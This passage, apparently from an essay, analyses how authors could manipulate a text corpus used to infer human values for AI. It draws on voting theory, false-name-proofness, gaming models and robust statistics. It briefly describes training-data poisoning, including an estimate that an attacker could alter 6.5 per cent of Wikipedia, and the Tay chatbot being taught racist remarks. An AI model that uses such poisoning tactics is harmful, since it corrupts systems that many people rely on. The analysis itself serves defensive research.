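A system might instead decide separately whether to adopt each principle on a list. Bonifacio and Fioravanti report a result by Fioravanti and Jordi Massó for authors with separable preferences, who think that adding a principle they like improves any set and adding one they dislike makes it worse. If every set of principles must be a possible output, the only rules that are both strategy-proof and weakly false-name-proof are quota rules with extreme quotas, which adopt a principle either if anyone supports it or only if everyone does.

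The first kind of quota, applied to the internet, would fill the list with everything anyone has ever advocated, including cruelty, and the second would probably leave it empty. A designer could use different quotas for different principles, for example protecting an interest if anybody claims it and granting the system a new power only if nobody objects. But a single text would then be enough to create a protected interest or block a power, and an adversarial author could write hundreds.

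Dropping strategy-proofness allows some less extreme rules. One of them counts each distinct list once and adopts every principle that appears in more than half of them. Copying a list has no effect under this rule, but adding variations of it can. Suppose thousands of authors support only B, thousands more support B and C, and one supports only A. The distinct lists are {B}, {B, C} and {A}, so the system adopts only B. If the lone supporter of A then adds two false lists, {A, B} and {A, C}, A and B each appear in three of the five lists, and the system adopts both.

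This rule also relies on separable preferences. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe a hiring committee member who would gladly appoint either Borda or Condorcet but expects chaos if both join the department. Suppose the other members submit two lists, one with Borda alone and one with both. If she submits nothing, Condorcet is on only half of the lists, so the committee hires only Borda. If she submits a list with Condorcet alone, both candidates appear on two lists out of three and the committee hires both, which is worse for her than if she had abstained.

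Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that this problem is general. If authors may have any preferences over sets, no rule can be weakly false-name-proof, satisfy participation, allow every set as an output, use only each author's favourite set and treat principles alike. Some rules have all these properties when preferences are separable, but if even one non-separable preference is also permitted, at least one of those rules loses one of these properties. Preferences over values are often non-separable, because whether someone wants one principle can depend on which others are chosen. Someone might accept an AI system that obeys its users, or one that pursues its own goals without supervision, but be horrified by one that switches between the two as it likes.

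### How many copies a lie is worth

These results show only whether each tactic is profitable. In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) compare how much a voter gains from lying and from copying. They imagine a voter, Alice, who could spend election day either working out the best lie or driving neighbours who share her views to the polls. They ask how many neighbours she would need to drive to do at least as well as she would by lying.

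A rule's manipulation leverage is the smallest number k such that, in every profile with n authors, an author with k or more extra copies of her true report does at least as well as she could by lying without copies. If no such number exists, the leverage is infinite. A strategy-proof rule has zero leverage if extra copies never make the output worse for their author.

The ninth author's case illustrates the definition. When the system counted first places, she got B instead of A by pretending to favour B. To do at least as well honestly, she needs C to overtake A and B, which have four first places each. Three truthful copies only produce a tie, which A wins, so she needs four. Her lie is therefore worth four copies, the most that any lie can be worth with nine authors. Under the Borda count, an author who ranked the principles A, B, C could get A by reporting A, C, B. One truthful copy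 has the same effect, because A and B then tie at 14 points and A wins the tie.

| Rule | Manipulation leverage, with n authors and m principles | About a million authors, ten principles |
|---|---|---|
| Most first places (plurality) | (n − 1)/2, rounded up | About 500,000 |
| Instant runoff | n − 1 | About a million |
| Borda count | m − 2 | 8 |
| One point each for first and second place | Infinite | Infinite |

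Under the last rule, copies can fail altogether. Suppose everyone ranks the principles A, B, C. A and B tie, and the tie-break picks B. One author can make A win by reporting A, C, B. Adding truthful copies can't make A win, because each copy gives A and B the same number of points.

Unusually, Borda's leverage doesn't grow with the number of authors. Berker and colleagues show that a rule's leverage is at least (n − 1)/2 if it treats authors alike and always follows the larger group when the corpus contains only two different rankings. The bound doesn't apply to Borda, because a minority can sometimes defeat the majority's favourite by ranking it last.

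They also prove that no rule can do better than Borda by their measure if it treats authors alike and lets every principle win in some profile. With m principles, no bound below m − 2 copies can hold for every number of authors. So with a hundred principles, some lie is worth at least 98 copies. With three, the bound is only one copy, which the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem already implies.

Low leverage helps discourage lying if extra copies are expensive or have to come from real people. A voter who could do as well with eight like-minded neighbours as by lying has less reason to study the polls and work out a lie. Low leverage protects a corpus much less if false names cost a few cents each. Under the Borda count with ten principles, an author with eight false names does at least as well as she could by lying under her own. She doesn't need to know how the rule works or what anyone else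 has written, and she can use more than eight names. A designer who chose Borda to discourage lying might therefore receive enormous numbers of essays that state their authors' real values under false names.

Leverage also doesn't cover an author who lies under several names at once, since the definition compares many truthful copies with one lie. High leverage means only that a single lie can have as much effect as a great many copies. Flooding can still do harm, so a rule like instant runoff is open to both tactics.

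Copies can occasionally backfire. In an example by Berker and colleagues, 27 voters rank five candidates under instant runoff. One voter can get her third choice by lying. With two to six truthful copies she gets her second choice, but with eight to eighteen she gets her last, and her first choice is certain to win only with twenty or more. This risk would deter someone who had to guess what the others thought, but an author who can read the public corpus can calculate how many copies to publish.

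### Removing duplicates

An obvious response to flooding is to delete repeated texts, as AI companies commonly do when preparing training data. Bonifacio and Fioravanti note that a rule that depends only on the set of distinct reports is automatically false-name-proof in the weak sense. If the system takes the median of the distinct answers, the author at 9 gains nothing from a hundred copies.

But she can publish one essay for 8 and another for 10. The different answers are then 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10, with a median of 6, so two variations have the same effect as two copies did before. The system could also merge similar texts, but it would need a similarity threshold, and an author can guess the threshold and test her texts against it. A strict threshold would also merge essays by different people who happen to write about the same subject in the same way.

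Removing duplicates from sincere authors does more damage. Suppose a thousand people answer 4, one answers 8 and one answers 9. Removing duplicates leaves 4, 8 and 9, so the median is 8, although nearly everyone wanted 4. People often agree without copying each other, and many sincerely adopt other people's words when they sign a petition or recite a creed. A system that discards repetition gives a person with an unusual view more weight than a person with a common one.

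Removing repeated answers also gives sincere people a reason to lie. Suppose two of the five authors are at 9 and the others are at 2, 3 and 4. Removing the repeated 9 leaves 2, 3, 4 and 9. If the system takes the lower of the two middle answers, the output is 3. If one of the authors at 9 reports 10 instead, all five answers are different and the output rises to 4. The ordinary median of the sincere answers is already 4, and neither author at 9 could raise it by lying.

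Ten thousand people who sign the same letter can produce the same corpus as one person who signs it with ten thousand invented names. A rule that uses only the texts and the names on them has to treat the two cases alike. Counting the signatures gives the forger extra influence, but ignoring them discards the support of real signers. Better software for detecting similar texts can't resolve this, because the texts don't show whether the names belong to real people.

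### Making extra texts expensive

A false name, usually called a "Sybil" in computer security, is worth using only if it brings in more than it costs. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023) observe in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* that ordinary mechanism design implicitly assumes that a second identity has infinite cost, while most work on false names assumes it has none. Real costs lie in between.

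In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, Wagman and Conitzer calculated what a small voting cost makes possible when there are two alternatives. Each person's first vote is free, and every further vote costs c, measured as a share of the value they place on getting their favourite. If c is zero, the best rule picks an alternative that has all the votes and otherwise flips a coin, even when the votes are 100 to 1.

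If c is positive, the system can respond to the size of the lead. When both alternatives have at least one vote and A leads by d votes, the best rule selects A with probability

½ + cd,

or with certainty once this reaches 1. An extra vote then raises the chance of success by at most c, so it is never worth more than it costs. With c = 0.15, a lead of five votes to two gives A a probability of 0.95. As the number of voters grows, close results become rarer, and the probability that the rule picks the true majority's favourite approaches 1.

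This is much better than a coin flip, but the required lead depends on how much people care. Suppose a false name costs two dollars and the most interested author would pay a million dollars to get the outcome she wants. Then c is 0.000002, and the majority is certain to win only if its lead is at least 250,000. If a million authors split 55 to 45 per cent, the majority wins with a probability of 0.7. The designer must also know the price of a false name and how much the most interested author would pay, and advances in AI keep lowering the price of a false name.

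Groups that share the cost weaken the rule further. In Wagman and Conitzer's example, two people support each alternative and c is again 0.15. If both supporters of A cast an extra vote, A's chance rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so each gains 0.3 and pays 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer also found the best rule that withstands such groups, but it can do badly even when many people vote. With c = 0.1, if each voter's chance of preferring A is between one-third and two-thirds, the rule contradicts the majority at least 40 per cent of the time once enough people vote. Religions, political parties and campaigns for animals all consist of people who could share costs in this way.

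A small cost per name also does little to deter false names when each name brings a separate chance of a prize. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna consider a reward of 10 that goes to one participating name at random, with each name costing 0.1. If there are three other names, a person with one name expects to gain 2.4 and a person with two expects 3.8. The expected gain is highest, at about 6.8, with fourteen names. Random dictatorship has the same structure, since each extra name is another chance to be drawn.

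Their remedy is to shrink the total reward as more names take part. If participants can add names freely, they gain nothing from a second name only if each name's share at least halves whenever another joins. Twenty honest participants would then have to share less than a twenty-thousandth of the original reward. A system that picks an author at random would have to ignore everyone nearly all the time and follow the designer's default.

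A charge per text can also skew a corpus towards campaigners. Wagman and Conitzer can make the first vote free because they assume that everyone already has an account. A system that can't recognise an author's first text has to charge for every text. A sincere author with little hope of changing the output would then have no reason to pay, while the campaigners who care most would still pay.

### Checking who the authors are

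If the system could verify that each name belongs to a different living person, the author at 9 could submit only one answer, and the median would be strategy-proof again. Wagman and Conitzer mention an earlier proposal to verify identities only as much as needed to remove the incentive to use false names. A cap on how far each author can move the output needs the same check, because an author with forty names could otherwise move it by up to forty times the cap.

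Verification would exclude most of the existing corpus, because nobody can now check who wrote an anonymous pamphlet or an old forum post. It would also exclude people who can write honestly only under a false name, such as dissidents or employees who describe cruelty at a slaughterhouse. Their texts may be especially valuable as evidence, since they took a risk to publish them. As a compromise, the system could learn facts and arguments from unverified texts but count only verified authors when it weighs values, though values are often hard to separate from facts and arguments.

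Even with perfect identity checks, a campaign could pay verified people to put their names on essays written by a chatbot. This costs more than inventing names, so verification is best understood as a way to make false reports more expensive.

Designers who can't remove every false name can protect the status quo by adding virtual votes for it. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) study such rules in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*. The virtual votes work much like the fixed votes in Moulin's medians. Suppose 70 real authors and 30 false names vote on a proposed change, and the system adds 30 votes against it. If all the false names support the change, it passes only if more than half of the real authors do too. If they all oppose it, it passes only with the support of at least 66 real authors. With 40 false names and 60 real authors, the same method would need 40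 virtual votes. If all the false names then opposed the change, it would lose 80 to 60 even if every real author supported it.

The calculation changes when some real people are silent. Suppose 20 of the 70 real authors write nothing, and all 20 oppose the change. The system then has to add 50 virtual votes against the change to be sure that the 30 false names can't force it through against a majority of the 70. But then the 50 who write can never bring about a change that the false names oppose, because even if all 50 agree, they lose by 50 to 80.

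Meir and colleagues prove that no rule offers a better trade-off if any of the real voters might be the silent ones. The trade-off improves if chance decides who takes part, and improves further if each silent person's vote goes to the active voter with the closest views. An AI system might similarly estimate what silent people want by looking at what people who resemble them have written. But this would work as it does in Meir and colleagues' model only if the people who write were a random sample of everyone, and people rarely write about hen cages unless they already care about them.

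## A reader that infers why authors wrote

An AI system that can estimate what silent people want can presumably also look behind what other people write. The rules so far take each text as its author's report, but human readers seldom do. Someone who reads an egg farmer's letter against a ban on hen cages allows for the fact that he sells eggs. A system with far more knowledge and patience, called "the reader" from here on, could make such allowances for every text in the corpus. This is probably the most serious reason to think that manipulation won't matter, and the argument runs as follows:

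1. Texts carry traces of their authors' motives, such as who paid them, what they stood to gain and what they wrote elsewhere.
2. A capable enough reader can use these traces to work out what each author really values, even if the text misstates it.
3. The reader bases its output on the values it infers, and ignores what the texts claim.
4. A false text therefore leaves the output where a sincere one would have left it, so nobody gains by writing one.

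Writing under false names would fail too, because such a reader could recognise that one person wrote all forty essays. Yudkowsky's machine would have had brain readouts, which authors can't choose. This reader has only letters from Fred, not brain readouts, but it has also read everyone else's letters.

### The reader is part of the rule

Suppose the reader takes the mean of the positions it infers. The author at 9 writes as though she believed in 10, but the reader still infers 9, and the mean stays at 4.8. She would still prefer a mean of 5, and she can get it if she can write any text that makes the reader infer 10. People who really believe in 10 must be able to write such a text, or the reader would misjudge them. So she writes what one of them would have written, including the doubts and digressions of a sincere person. The reader can prevent this only by using information about her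 that she can't fake.

Reading, discounting and correcting are steps in one procedure that turns texts into a description of values. That procedure is an aggregation rule, so Gibbard's theorem applies to it however intelligent the reader is.

Economists call the underlying idea the revelation principle, and Gibbard formulated its first version in the 1973 article that contains his theorem. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007), the principle lets a researcher looking for the best possible mechanism consider only those in which people report their private information directly and have no reason to lie. Any other mechanism can be converted into one of these by adding a machine that takes people's true preferences and plays their best strategies for them. The ghostwriters who extended Gibbard's theorem from rankings to essays were such a machine. Authors could use the same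 ghostwriters with a brilliant reader, so the theorem holds for that reader too.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) applies the theorem to a machine that infers values from behaviour. The machine observes several people each performing a task, infers the goals that best explain what they did, assuming that they plan well but imperfectly, and acts on those goals. This kind of inference matches the average of what people demonstrate, so each person can calculate her most useful false demonstration by multiplying the result she wants by the number of people and subtracting the total of what the others demonstrate. In the same way, the author at 9 could move the mean to 9 by reporting 30, which is 5 × 9 − 15. A computer can find the best false demonstration quickly, and in a small simulated world that demonstration differed from what the person would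 have done alone.

### What the reply leaves open

Gibbard's theorem uses a strict standard, under which each author must have a text that serves her best whatever the others write. A weaker standard, Bayesian Nash equilibrium, requires only that her text be best on average, given her beliefs about the others' values and how they will write. Some rules that fail the first standard pass the second. For example, if the system adopts the principle ranked first most often and breaks ties at random, an author who thinks everyone else is equally likely to hold any ranking does best to name her favourite. But this incentive to be honest depends on her not knowing the others' rankings, and in a public corpus she can read the other essays before writing her own.

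A rule may also have several equilibria. Authors might write sincerely because they expect others to, or exaggerate because they expect others to exaggerate. In 1977, the economist Eric Maskin gave the first general account of when a designer can exclude the bad equilibria.

Even a good equilibrium can waste information that everyone would like to use. The Nobel Prize page gives the example of Erika, who may sell a piano to Peter. They name prices at the same time, and if his is higher, they trade at the midpoint. She asks for more than the piano is worth to her, he offers less than it is worth to him, and each expects this of the other. If both valuations are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, in the best equilibrium they trade only when the piano is worth at least ¼ more to him than to her. Seven out of sixteen worthwhile sales therefore fail, even though each understands the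 other's motives.

The more promising case that Gibbard's theorem doesn't cover is evidence that authors can't fake without giving something up. Players in the theorem care only about the final outcome, so they don't mind which action they take to reach it. In real life, someone who buys expensive eggs every week for ten years pays for them whether or not an AI system ever finds out.

Fickinger and colleagues show how much the direct consequences of a person's actions can reduce her incentive to mislead the machine. Suppose her possible utilities are whole numbers from 0 to M, and she cares more than M times as much about the direct consequences of her own action as about what the machine does. She then loses more than M by choosing any action other than her favourite, and can never gain more than M from the machine's response. She therefore acts as she would if nobody were watching, and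 any rule becomes strategy-proof. Direct consequences also help when she cares about them less. With three voters and three options, a voter can gain by lying for a third of the possible utilities if her vote has no direct consequences, but for only a ninth if she cares about them as much as about the result.

A corpus contains some evidence of this kind, such as wills and resignation letters. But an essay in praise of hens takes an afternoon to write, or costs a few cents with a chatbot. When enough depends on it, people also fake evidence that takes effort or sacrifice to produce. *Score-based mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2024) mentions families who give false addresses to get into good schools and doctors who escalate treatment to move patients up organ waiting lists.

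The revelation principle takes a different form when evidence is costly to falsify. Submitting evidence then counts as an action with its own cost, and the best rule may call for people to submit falsified evidence. Likewise, the best reader might expect some exaggeration and allow for it, though how much to allow for remains a question.

### How well language models judge motives

The objection is about a reader much better than any that exists, so the failings of current language models can't refute it, though they do show which part of the job is hard.

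Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, started with a game in which one player estimates a quantity and then sees another player's number, either as deliberate advice or by secretly observing the other's real answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, like people, moved their estimates less towards advice than towards answers observed secretly. A further experiment gave models product recommendations, varying how close the speaker was to the listener and what the speaker was paid to recommend the product. Models without extended reasoning discounted the paid recommendations much as people did, with correlations above 0.9. Reasoning models did so less reliably.

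The results were much worse for 300 real sponsored advertisements from YouTube videos. The models' judgments of the products had a correlation below 0.2 with those of a rational listener who allows for the speaker's interests. Prompts that drew attention to intentions and incentives improved the match considerably, so part of the problem was that the models didn't take these into account unprompted. These models are old, and newer ones may do better. But the task was also easier than reading a corpus, because sponsored advertisements are openly paid for.

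More recent models still seem charitable about people's motives. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) asked models why a doctor had reported a colleague's fraudulent billing. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemma 4 all credited him with more concern for others than people did, less self-interest and less wish to harm the colleague. In a similar story about an insurance employee, 8 to 16 per cent of people's own explanations mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues. At most 1 per cent of Gemma 4's answers mentioned such a wish, but 55 to 93 per cent did when the story included a grudge.

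Nobody knows the true motive of a fictional whistleblower, so the people in the study may have been too cynical. The study also relies mainly on one scenario. Still, a reader that suspects bad motives only when the text gives a reason to suspect them is easy to deceive, because a competent manipulator leaves that reason out.

### A model of gaming

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a decision-maker who knows how people game the data and corrects for it as well as possible. Their examples are search engines, lenders and colleges, but the model also fits a reader that estimates authors' positions from their texts.

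An author's true position is η, and her text expresses position x. The reader's estimate of her position is

y = βx + β₀,

where β is the weight it gives to the text and β₀ is a constant. Her ability to game is γ, which covers her skill, her resources and how much she cares, and m is how easy manipulation is for everybody. In one version of the model, she sets the benefit mγy against a cost of (x − η)²/2, which grows ever faster as she moves away from her true position. One more unit of exaggeration is worth mβγ to her and costs x − η, so she stops where the two are equal:

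x = η + mβγ.

The more weight the reader gives to texts, the more the author exaggerates. A negative γ means the author wants to push the estimate down.

Let m be 1, and let η and γ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The best constant β₀ is then 0, and the reader's error is

y − η = β(η + βγ) − η = β²γ − (1 − β)η.

The average squared error, or loss, is therefore (1 − β)² + β⁴. The first term is the error from giving texts too little weight, and the second is the error from gaming.

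| Weight β | How the reader arrives at it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It ignores the texts | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | It commits to the best weight in advance | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | It keeps adjusting to the texts it sees | 0.32 |
| 1 | It takes texts at face value | 1.00 |

A reader that takes texts at face value, giving them a weight of 1, does no better than one that ignores them. If it starts there and learns, it finds that half the variation in the texts comes from gaming, so it would do better with a weight of 0.5. Authors then game less, which raises the best weight to 0.8. Further adjustments move the weight to 0.61, then 0.73, and it settles at about 0.68, where it is the best response to the texts it leads authors to write.

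The reader would do better still if it kept its weight at 0.59. A weight of 0.68 is the best one for the texts it already has, so a slightly lower weight would barely reduce its accuracy on them. But authors game less when the weight is lower, which makes their texts more informative.

Information is lost because authors vary in gaming ability. At a weight of 0.68, an author whose true position is 1 and who never games writes x = 1. So does an author whose true position is 0.32 and whose γ is 1. Even a very intelligent reader cannot tell them apart from the text alone. If every author exaggerated by the same known amount, such as 0.68 when everyone's γ is 1, the reader could subtract it from each text and recover every position exactly, at least on an unlimited scale. On a scale that stops at 10, authors at 9.5 and 10 might both write 10, and Frankel and Kartik note that this kind of ceiling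 also destroys information.

A reader that infers motives is in effect estimating γ. If it could predict 90 per cent of the variance in γ from an author's employer, friends and earlier writing, the lowest achievable loss would fall from 0.29 to about 0.07. That is a large improvement, but it assumes that authors can't manipulate the evidence about γ as well, and a skilled campaigner has good reason to appear sincere.

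But progress in AI also makes manipulation easier. If m rises from 1 to 10 while the reader learns nothing more about γ, the weight settles at 0.2 and the loss at 0.80. Even committing to the best weight, about 0.16, only reduces the loss to 0.77.

Having many authors doesn't necessarily help either. If the reader only needs their average position, individual differences in gaming cancel out, and it can subtract the average push. But it has to know the average push, which depends on whether the campaigners for hens outnumber the campaigners for cheap eggs and are more skilful. This probably varies from one question to the next, and if so, the same model applies with questions in place of authors.

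### Holding the reader to its weight

The weight of 0.59 works only if authors believe the reader will use it. Once they have written on that basis, the reader could reduce its loss from 0.29 to 0.26 by raising the weight to 0.74, because the texts already exist and a higher weight can no longer encourage gaming. Authors who foresee this will write for a higher weight from the start, and the weight returns to 0.68.

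For a corpus, the promise also has to last a long time, because companies will still be training systems on today's writing in ten or fifty years, and a company can't bind its competitors or successors. Frankel and Kartik argue that a bank that makes less than full use of credit data puts itself at a disadvantage to other banks, so they expect banks in a competitive market to give the data the weight they would choose without a commitment. AI companies that train on the same public web would face the same pressure. A government could intervene, but it would have to check how much weight a trained model gives to a certain kind of text, and the rule would have to hold in other countries too.

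Another approach is to have one party read the data and another make the decision. Frankel and Kartik describe related work by Ian Ball in which an intermediary commits to a way of summarising the data, and the decision-maker is then free to use the summary in any way. An archive could similarly publish estimates of people's values and keep the texts private. This might work for private letters or survey answers, but anyone can copy a public essay.

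Perez-Richet and Skreta find several settings in which the best rule does not require committing to a decision in advance, because a third party who decides freely would make the same choice. In these settings, a person seeking approval must submit evidence that is hard to falsify, which is quite different from a public corpus.

A very capable reader might keep promises, including promises that other people made on its behalf. That would solve the problem if authors could be confident of it, but they have to decide what to write before the reader exists. Capping each author's influence requires the same kind of commitment, since it also means ignoring evidence that a later reader might want to use.

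### Freezing the corpus

The simplest commitment is the cutoff date described earlier. In Frankel and Kartik's model, an author who expects a weight of 0 writes x = η, so authors wrote old texts as they would with no AI reader in mind. The reader can give these texts full weight without loss.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay was meant to learn from conversations on Twitter in 2016, but in less than a day a group of pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues point out that the pranksters, unlike people writing in ordinary chat logs, knew there was a system to manipulate. The pranksters sent many extreme messages, much as authors can exaggerate in their texts and write more of them.

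Freezing the corpus excludes only authors who wrote to influence AI. A 1955 egg advertisement was written to influence shoppers, and a politician's memoirs to influence voters or posterity. In the model, η is what an author writes when the reader's rule gives her no reason to adjust, and this may be far from what she values. Wu and colleagues observe that much of the information online comes from people who wanted to influence others, including newspaper columnists, partisans and reviewers. The reader still has to infer which authors were flattering a patron or selling a product.

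The reader has a great advantage, however, because the authors can't respond. If it discovers how advertisers exaggerated in 1955, those advertisers can't change tactics, so each improvement in its methods is permanent. The argument at the start of this section therefore holds for a frozen corpus. A good enough reader could detect much of the manipulation in such a corpus, although authors whose motives left no trace would still mislead it.

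Living people can still influence a frozen corpus by choosing which old letters to digitise or by forging letters with old dates. Checking documents against copies that libraries made before the cutoff would limit forgery, but a newly discovered diary would have no such copy.

The greater drawback is still that the reader learns nothing from anyone who writes after the cutoff. In the worked case, the loss is 1 for each new author, compared with 0.29 under the best weight.

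A freeze is also hard to maintain because its success gives the reader a reason to end it. If authors believe in the freeze, they have no AI reader to aim at, so their new texts are as honest in this respect as the old ones. The reader could then reduce its loss on the new texts from 1 to 0 by breaking the promise and giving them full weight. This gain grows as people believe in the freeze more firmly.

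As a compromise, the reader could give old texts full weight and new ones a weight of 0.59. Its estimate of each new author would then depend partly on her text and partly on its prior assumptions about her, which it would have learned mostly from authors who have died.

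## Contaminated data and what estimators can withstand

To settle on a weight such as 0.59, the reader has to know how much authors vary in their ability to game it. Robust statistics can be used without that knowledge. Statisticians in this field assume that some share of the data may be anything, and calculate how far the worst possible data could push an estimate. They treat some authors as adversarial, so they study how much damage a false text can do, whether or not its author gains from it.

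*Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw, 2019) gives an example using the logarithms of ten people's annual incomes. Nine earn between about $14,000 and $35,000, and the tenth earns about $4 million. The mean logarithm for the nine is 9.97, which corresponds to an income of about $21,000. Including the tenth raises the mean to 10.49, or about $36,000, which is more than any of the nine earns. The median moves only from 9.96 to 9.98.

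The tenth income is also hard to detect with a common rule, which flags a value as an outlier if it lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. The tenth income raises the standard deviation from 0.27 to 1.68, so it lies only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean and is not flagged. It lies 31 units out if we measure from the median and base the unit on the spread of the middle half of the data. A system that deletes suspicious texts and averages the rest can fail in the same way. As Loh (2023) points out in *Robust statistics*, such a system may need a robust estimate before it can tell which data are suspicious.

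### What the adversary may change

In 1964 Peter Huber proposed the standard model of contamination. Each data point comes from the honest distribution F₀ with probability 1 − ε, and from some other distribution H with probability ε:

F = (1 − ε)F₀ + εH.

For a corpus, F₀ describes the positions of sincere authors, H describes what the adversaries write, and ε is the contaminated fraction. H can be any distribution, and the statistician doesn't know it. In this model, the adversaries can only add data, and they have to choose H without seeing the honest data.

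*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes a stronger model without either limit, in which an adversary inspects all n honest data points and replaces up to εn of them with anything she likes.

A corpus lies between the two models. A campaigner can read the public essays before writing her own, but she usually can't delete other people's. Texts that anyone can edit are an exception. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia, or about 0.27 per cent of one widely used training set.

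Both models take the contaminated fraction ε as given, but an adversary can raise it in a corpus by writing more documents or using more names. A guarantee for 10 per cent contamination does not apply once false names exceed 10 per cent, and it does not prevent them from exceeding that level. The guarantees in this field therefore don't remove the need to check who wrote what.

### Mean, trimmed mean and median

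The breakdown point is the smallest share of contaminated data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. To see how it differs between rules, suppose the five authors with honest answers 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9 report on a scale with no upper limit, and adversaries replace some of the highest answers with 100. The trimmed mean here drops the lowest and highest answers and averages the other three.

| Rule | All honest | One answer replaced | Two replaced | Breakdown point |
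|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.8 | 23 | 41.8 | 1/5 |
| Trimmed mean | 4.3 | 4.3 | 35.7 | 2/5 |
| Median | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3/5 |

With n authors, the mean's breakdown point is 1/n, which is practically zero in a large corpus, while the median's is about one half. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) credits David Donoho and Huber with the classic result that no translation-equivariant estimator can do better. An estimator is translation-equivariant if adding a constant to all the data adds the same constant to the estimate. Once half the data are false, there is no way to tell from the data alone which half that is.

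Rules that follow the data less closely can withstand more corruption, and a rule that ignores the corpus never breaks down. If the designer adds two fixed votes at 3, as in Moulin's medians, adversaries must control four of the five authors to push the output arbitrarily far.

An estimate can be badly wrong well before it breaks down. Suppose honest answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and 10 per cent of the corpus is false. Adversaries do most damage to the median by putting all their answers on one side of it, say above. The half of the corpus below the median is then entirely honest. Honest answers make up 90 per cent of the corpus, so 50/90, or 55.6 per cent, of them lie below the median, which puts it 0.14σ above the centre of the honest distribution. The median is the same however far above it the false answers are.

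In general, Loh shows that the worst shift b satisfies (1 − ε)Φ(b/σ) = ½, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above its centre. Hence

b = σΦ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

The last two columns below apply this to a 0-to-10 scale, with honest answers centred on 5 and σ = 2, and compare the result with the worst shift of the mean.

| Contamination | Worst shift of the median | In points on the scale | Worst shift of the mean, in points |
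|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01σ | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.14σ | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.57σ | 1.13 | 1.50 |
| 45% | 1.34σ | 2.67 | 2.25 |
| 50% | Unlimited | 5.00 | 2.50 |

On an unlimited scale, any level of contamination can shift the mean by any amount, but a scale with two ends limits the shift. In this example, the mean does better than the median above roughly 40 per cent contamination, because false answers can't go beyond 10. The usual case for the median is therefore much stronger when contamination is low than when it is high.

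No translation-equivariant rule has a smaller worst-case shift than the median on an unlimited scale. Suppose the positions in a corpus are symmetrical around 5, but with a flatter peak than honest answers would have. The honest centre could be at 5 − b with false answers added above 5, or at 5 + b with false answers added below 5. Both cases would produce the same corpus, so any rule must be wrong by at least b in one of them. More data doesn't help, because a larger corpus would have the same ambiguous shape.

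### The effect of one more text

In 1968 Frank Hampel introduced a measure for the opposite extreme, in which the contamination is a single text. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, describes it as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. If T(F) is the estimate for distribution F, and Δₓ is a distribution with all its weight at x, the influence function is

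IF(x) = lim [T((1 − t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)] / t as t → 0.

In a corpus of n authors, adding an author whose answer is x moves the estimate by about IF(x)/n, where IF is the estimator's influence function. For the mean, IF(x) is x minus the mean, so its size grows without limit as x moves away from the mean. For the trimmed mean, it also changes linearly near the centre but levels off farther out. For the median, its size is 1/(2f) wherever x is, where f is the density of answers at the median. If answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, this is about 1.25σ, so adding one author to a million moves the median by about 1.25σ/1,000,000.

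Multiplying the largest influence by ε gives a quick estimate of the damage from many texts. For the median, this estimate is 0.125σ at 10 per cent contamination, close to the exact 0.14σ. At 30 per cent it is 0.38σ, well below the exact 0.57σ. A textbook by Hampel and others, which Loh quotes, suggests relying on the estimate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point.

An estimator with a bounded influence function can still give one author a large influence in some corpora. If 501 authors answer 0 and 500 answer 10, the median is 0, but it jumps to 10 if one author changes their answer from 0 to 10. The density f at the median is zero here, so the formula 1/(2f) has no finite value. Moral questions that split people into two camps may produce data close to this example.

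Robust estimators also lose some precision when all the data are honest. For normal data, Rousseeuw puts the median's efficiency at 64 per cent, so it needs more than one and a half times as many authors as the mean to be equally precise. Huber's estimator recovers most of the loss. Each author's influence on the estimate grows in proportion to their distance from it up to a limit, then stays constant. With a limit of 1.345σ, the estimator's efficiency is 95 per cent and its breakdown point is still one half. In a corpus with millions of authors, precision is seldom a problem, so the median's lower efficiency matters little.

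An estimator can be robust without being strategy-proof. For example, the trimmed mean of the five honest answers is 4.3. If the author at 6 reports 9 instead, the answers left after trimming are 3, 4 and 9, and the output rises to 5.3, closer to the 6 he wants. A dictatorship is strategy-proof but not robust, because an adversary who takes the dictator's position controls the output. The median is unusual in being both robust and strategy-proof, at least on a single scale.

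### Many dimensions

A description of human values has many dimensions, and the error caused by false texts can accumulate across them. Suppose the system scores each author on 10,000 scales, and honest authors' scores are normally distributed on each scale with a standard deviation of 1 and independent across scales. If 10 per cent of the corpus is false and every false text scores high on every scale, the median on each scale moves by 0.14. The total error, measured as straight-line distance, is 0.14 × √10,000, or 14.

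An error of 14 puts the output 14 standard deviations from the centre in the direction of the error, because honest authors have a standard deviation of 1 in that direction. A typical honest author is farther from the centre overall, at about √10,000, or 100, but that distance is spread across many directions. If the false texts lean slightly towards obedience to authority on every question, the system could end up with a more authoritarian outlook than any sincere author, even though its answer to each question looks reasonable.

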